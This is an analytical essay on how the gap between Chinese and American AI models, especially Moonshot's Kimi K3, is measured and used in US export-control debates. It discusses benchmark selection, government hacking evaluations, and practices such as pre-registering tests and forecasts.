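Opponents of export controls often cite how close Chinese models are to American ones. Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China’s burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) reports that analysts thought K3 underscored the limits of the controls. Anthropic agrees that Chinese models are close but argues that Chinese labs keep up by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models, so the controls should be stricter. If the gap widened, supporters could say that the controls were working, and opponents could say that America was far enough ahead to sell more chips. The gap can't settle this argument unless both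 sides say beforehand what size would count against their position.

Anthropic wrote that the Chinese voices calling controls futile were mainly officials and state media, "likely angling to influence US policymakers", but offered no evidence for that motive. China Daily's October article doesn't fit this account well, because it reported several Chinese weaknesses. Yu Xiaohui, the former head of a state research academy, told the paper that Chinese models were broadly comparable in basic abilities but weaker at demanding reasoning and tool use. Tang Jie, a Tsinghua professor who co-founded Z.ai, said China still had to catch up in high-end chips.

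The article also quoted Zhang Yaqin, another Tsinghua professor, who said the gap had been two to three years before DeepSeek and was now two to three months. On the index that Epoch AI applies to both countries, the gap has not exceeded 14 months since 2023. Zhang's earlier figure therefore looks too high, which makes China's progress seem faster than it was.

Chinese developers have often been less optimistic. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said a Chinese company had at most a 20% chance of overtaking the leading American labs within three to five years. He said that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a great deal of its compute to research. Tang warned at the same event that the gap might be widening.

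Companies' statements that they are short of chips deserve some weight because companies usually want to look strong. But a company short of chips also benefits if governments believe the shortage is serious. The statements could reflect honest assessment, lobbying or both, so checking them against compute estimates is better than guessing at the speakers' motives.

### Deliberate selection or convenience?

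People can use a flattering measure without trying to mislead anyone. K3 topped Arena's front-end ranking within 24 hours of its release, while the government tests took a week. Reporters writing on the first day had little besides Arena, Artificial Analysis and Moonshot's own scores. Mythos was missing from the public rankings because the public couldn't use it, which made the American frontier look weaker.

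Government testers at UK AISI and CAISI said they could run only a few tests on K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it. So they estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, with a wider margin of error than in their estimates for other models.

Deliberate selection is harder to judge in Moonshot's case. It chose its 35 benchmarks and probably knew the results when it published them. But the absence of hacking tests doesn't prove that it hid bad scores, because it may never have run those tests. Better evidence would be an internal record of omitted results, or a pattern of dropping a measure whenever it became unfavourable.

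### Did a misleading figure change a decision?

Mowshowitz wrote that reasoning like Axios's had convinced many people in Washington and had "substantial policy impact", but he didn't link it to a particular decision. After K3's release, Trump threatened to block Chinese models and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of sanctions. Bessent's stated reason was alleged theft of intellectual property, a complaint that doesn't depend on the size of the gap between American and Chinese models.

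In December 2025, Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China. This was months before K3 and the 3% and 6% figures came out, so none of them can have influenced the decision. His announcement emphasised American jobs, manufacturing and the 25% cut the government would take.

Bloomberg reported at the time, citing a person familiar with the discussions, that Trump had also concluded the sales carried less risk because Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance. If so, the decision rested partly on a misleading comparison. Each Huawei system links many weaker chips, so Huawei can make few of these systems, and comparing one of them with one Nvidia system leaves that out.

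An account from one unnamed person doesn't prove that the comparison changed the decision. Trump might have approved the sales anyway, for the revenue or to improve relations with China. To show that the comparison mattered, we'd need the estimate officials gave him and some evidence that a different one would have led him to refuse. For now, we can say only that a misleading comparison may have contributed.

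Bad figures affect some decisions less than others. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369–22 to extend export controls to chips that Chinese companies use remotely. Estimates of this rented capacity run from 600,000 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents. An error within that range would not change the vote of a member who thinks 600,000 is already too many.

### Practices that limit selection

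The simplest protection is to choose the tests before seeing the results, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Applying one definition to both countries and reporting a range also helps, and Epoch AI does both in its record of China's lag since 2023.

Britain's AISI followed several good practices in its July study of open-weight models. It said it was judging hacking ability, not general AI strength. It ran open-weight and closed models on the same tests, including a set of 70 narrow tasks described by Clark, and gave a range instead of a single number. It also reported results on long attacks separately from results on short tasks.

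AISI said it chose GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro because they were the open-weight models most likely to lead at hacking. It then said it would test K3 on the same basis once Moonshot released the weights. This commitment made it harder to change the tests if K3 did surprisingly well or badly. The joint assessment published on 23 July didn't replace the promised test, because it used fewer tests and came before the planned release of the weights. AISI could have gone further by writing down what score would make it revise its estimate.

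A similarly careful version of the July headline would have been that K3 led at designing web pages, trailed badly at hacking, and matched American models about five months older (plausibly three to seven) on a general index. That is less dramatic than a claim that the American lead had been erased, but policymakers could use it.

When a forecast includes a date, everyone can later see whether it was wrong. scaling01 extended the trends on the Artificial Analysis index and projected that Moonshot would overtake Anthropic in February 2027. In early December 2026, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that Moonshot's newest model was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on that index, so the forecast will probably fail.

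A forecast would also have helped people judge K3. Mowshowitz noted that its preliminary score on Epoch AI's index fell exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. An analyst who had extended that line in June and written down the expected score would have had no reason to change the estimate based on K3's result.
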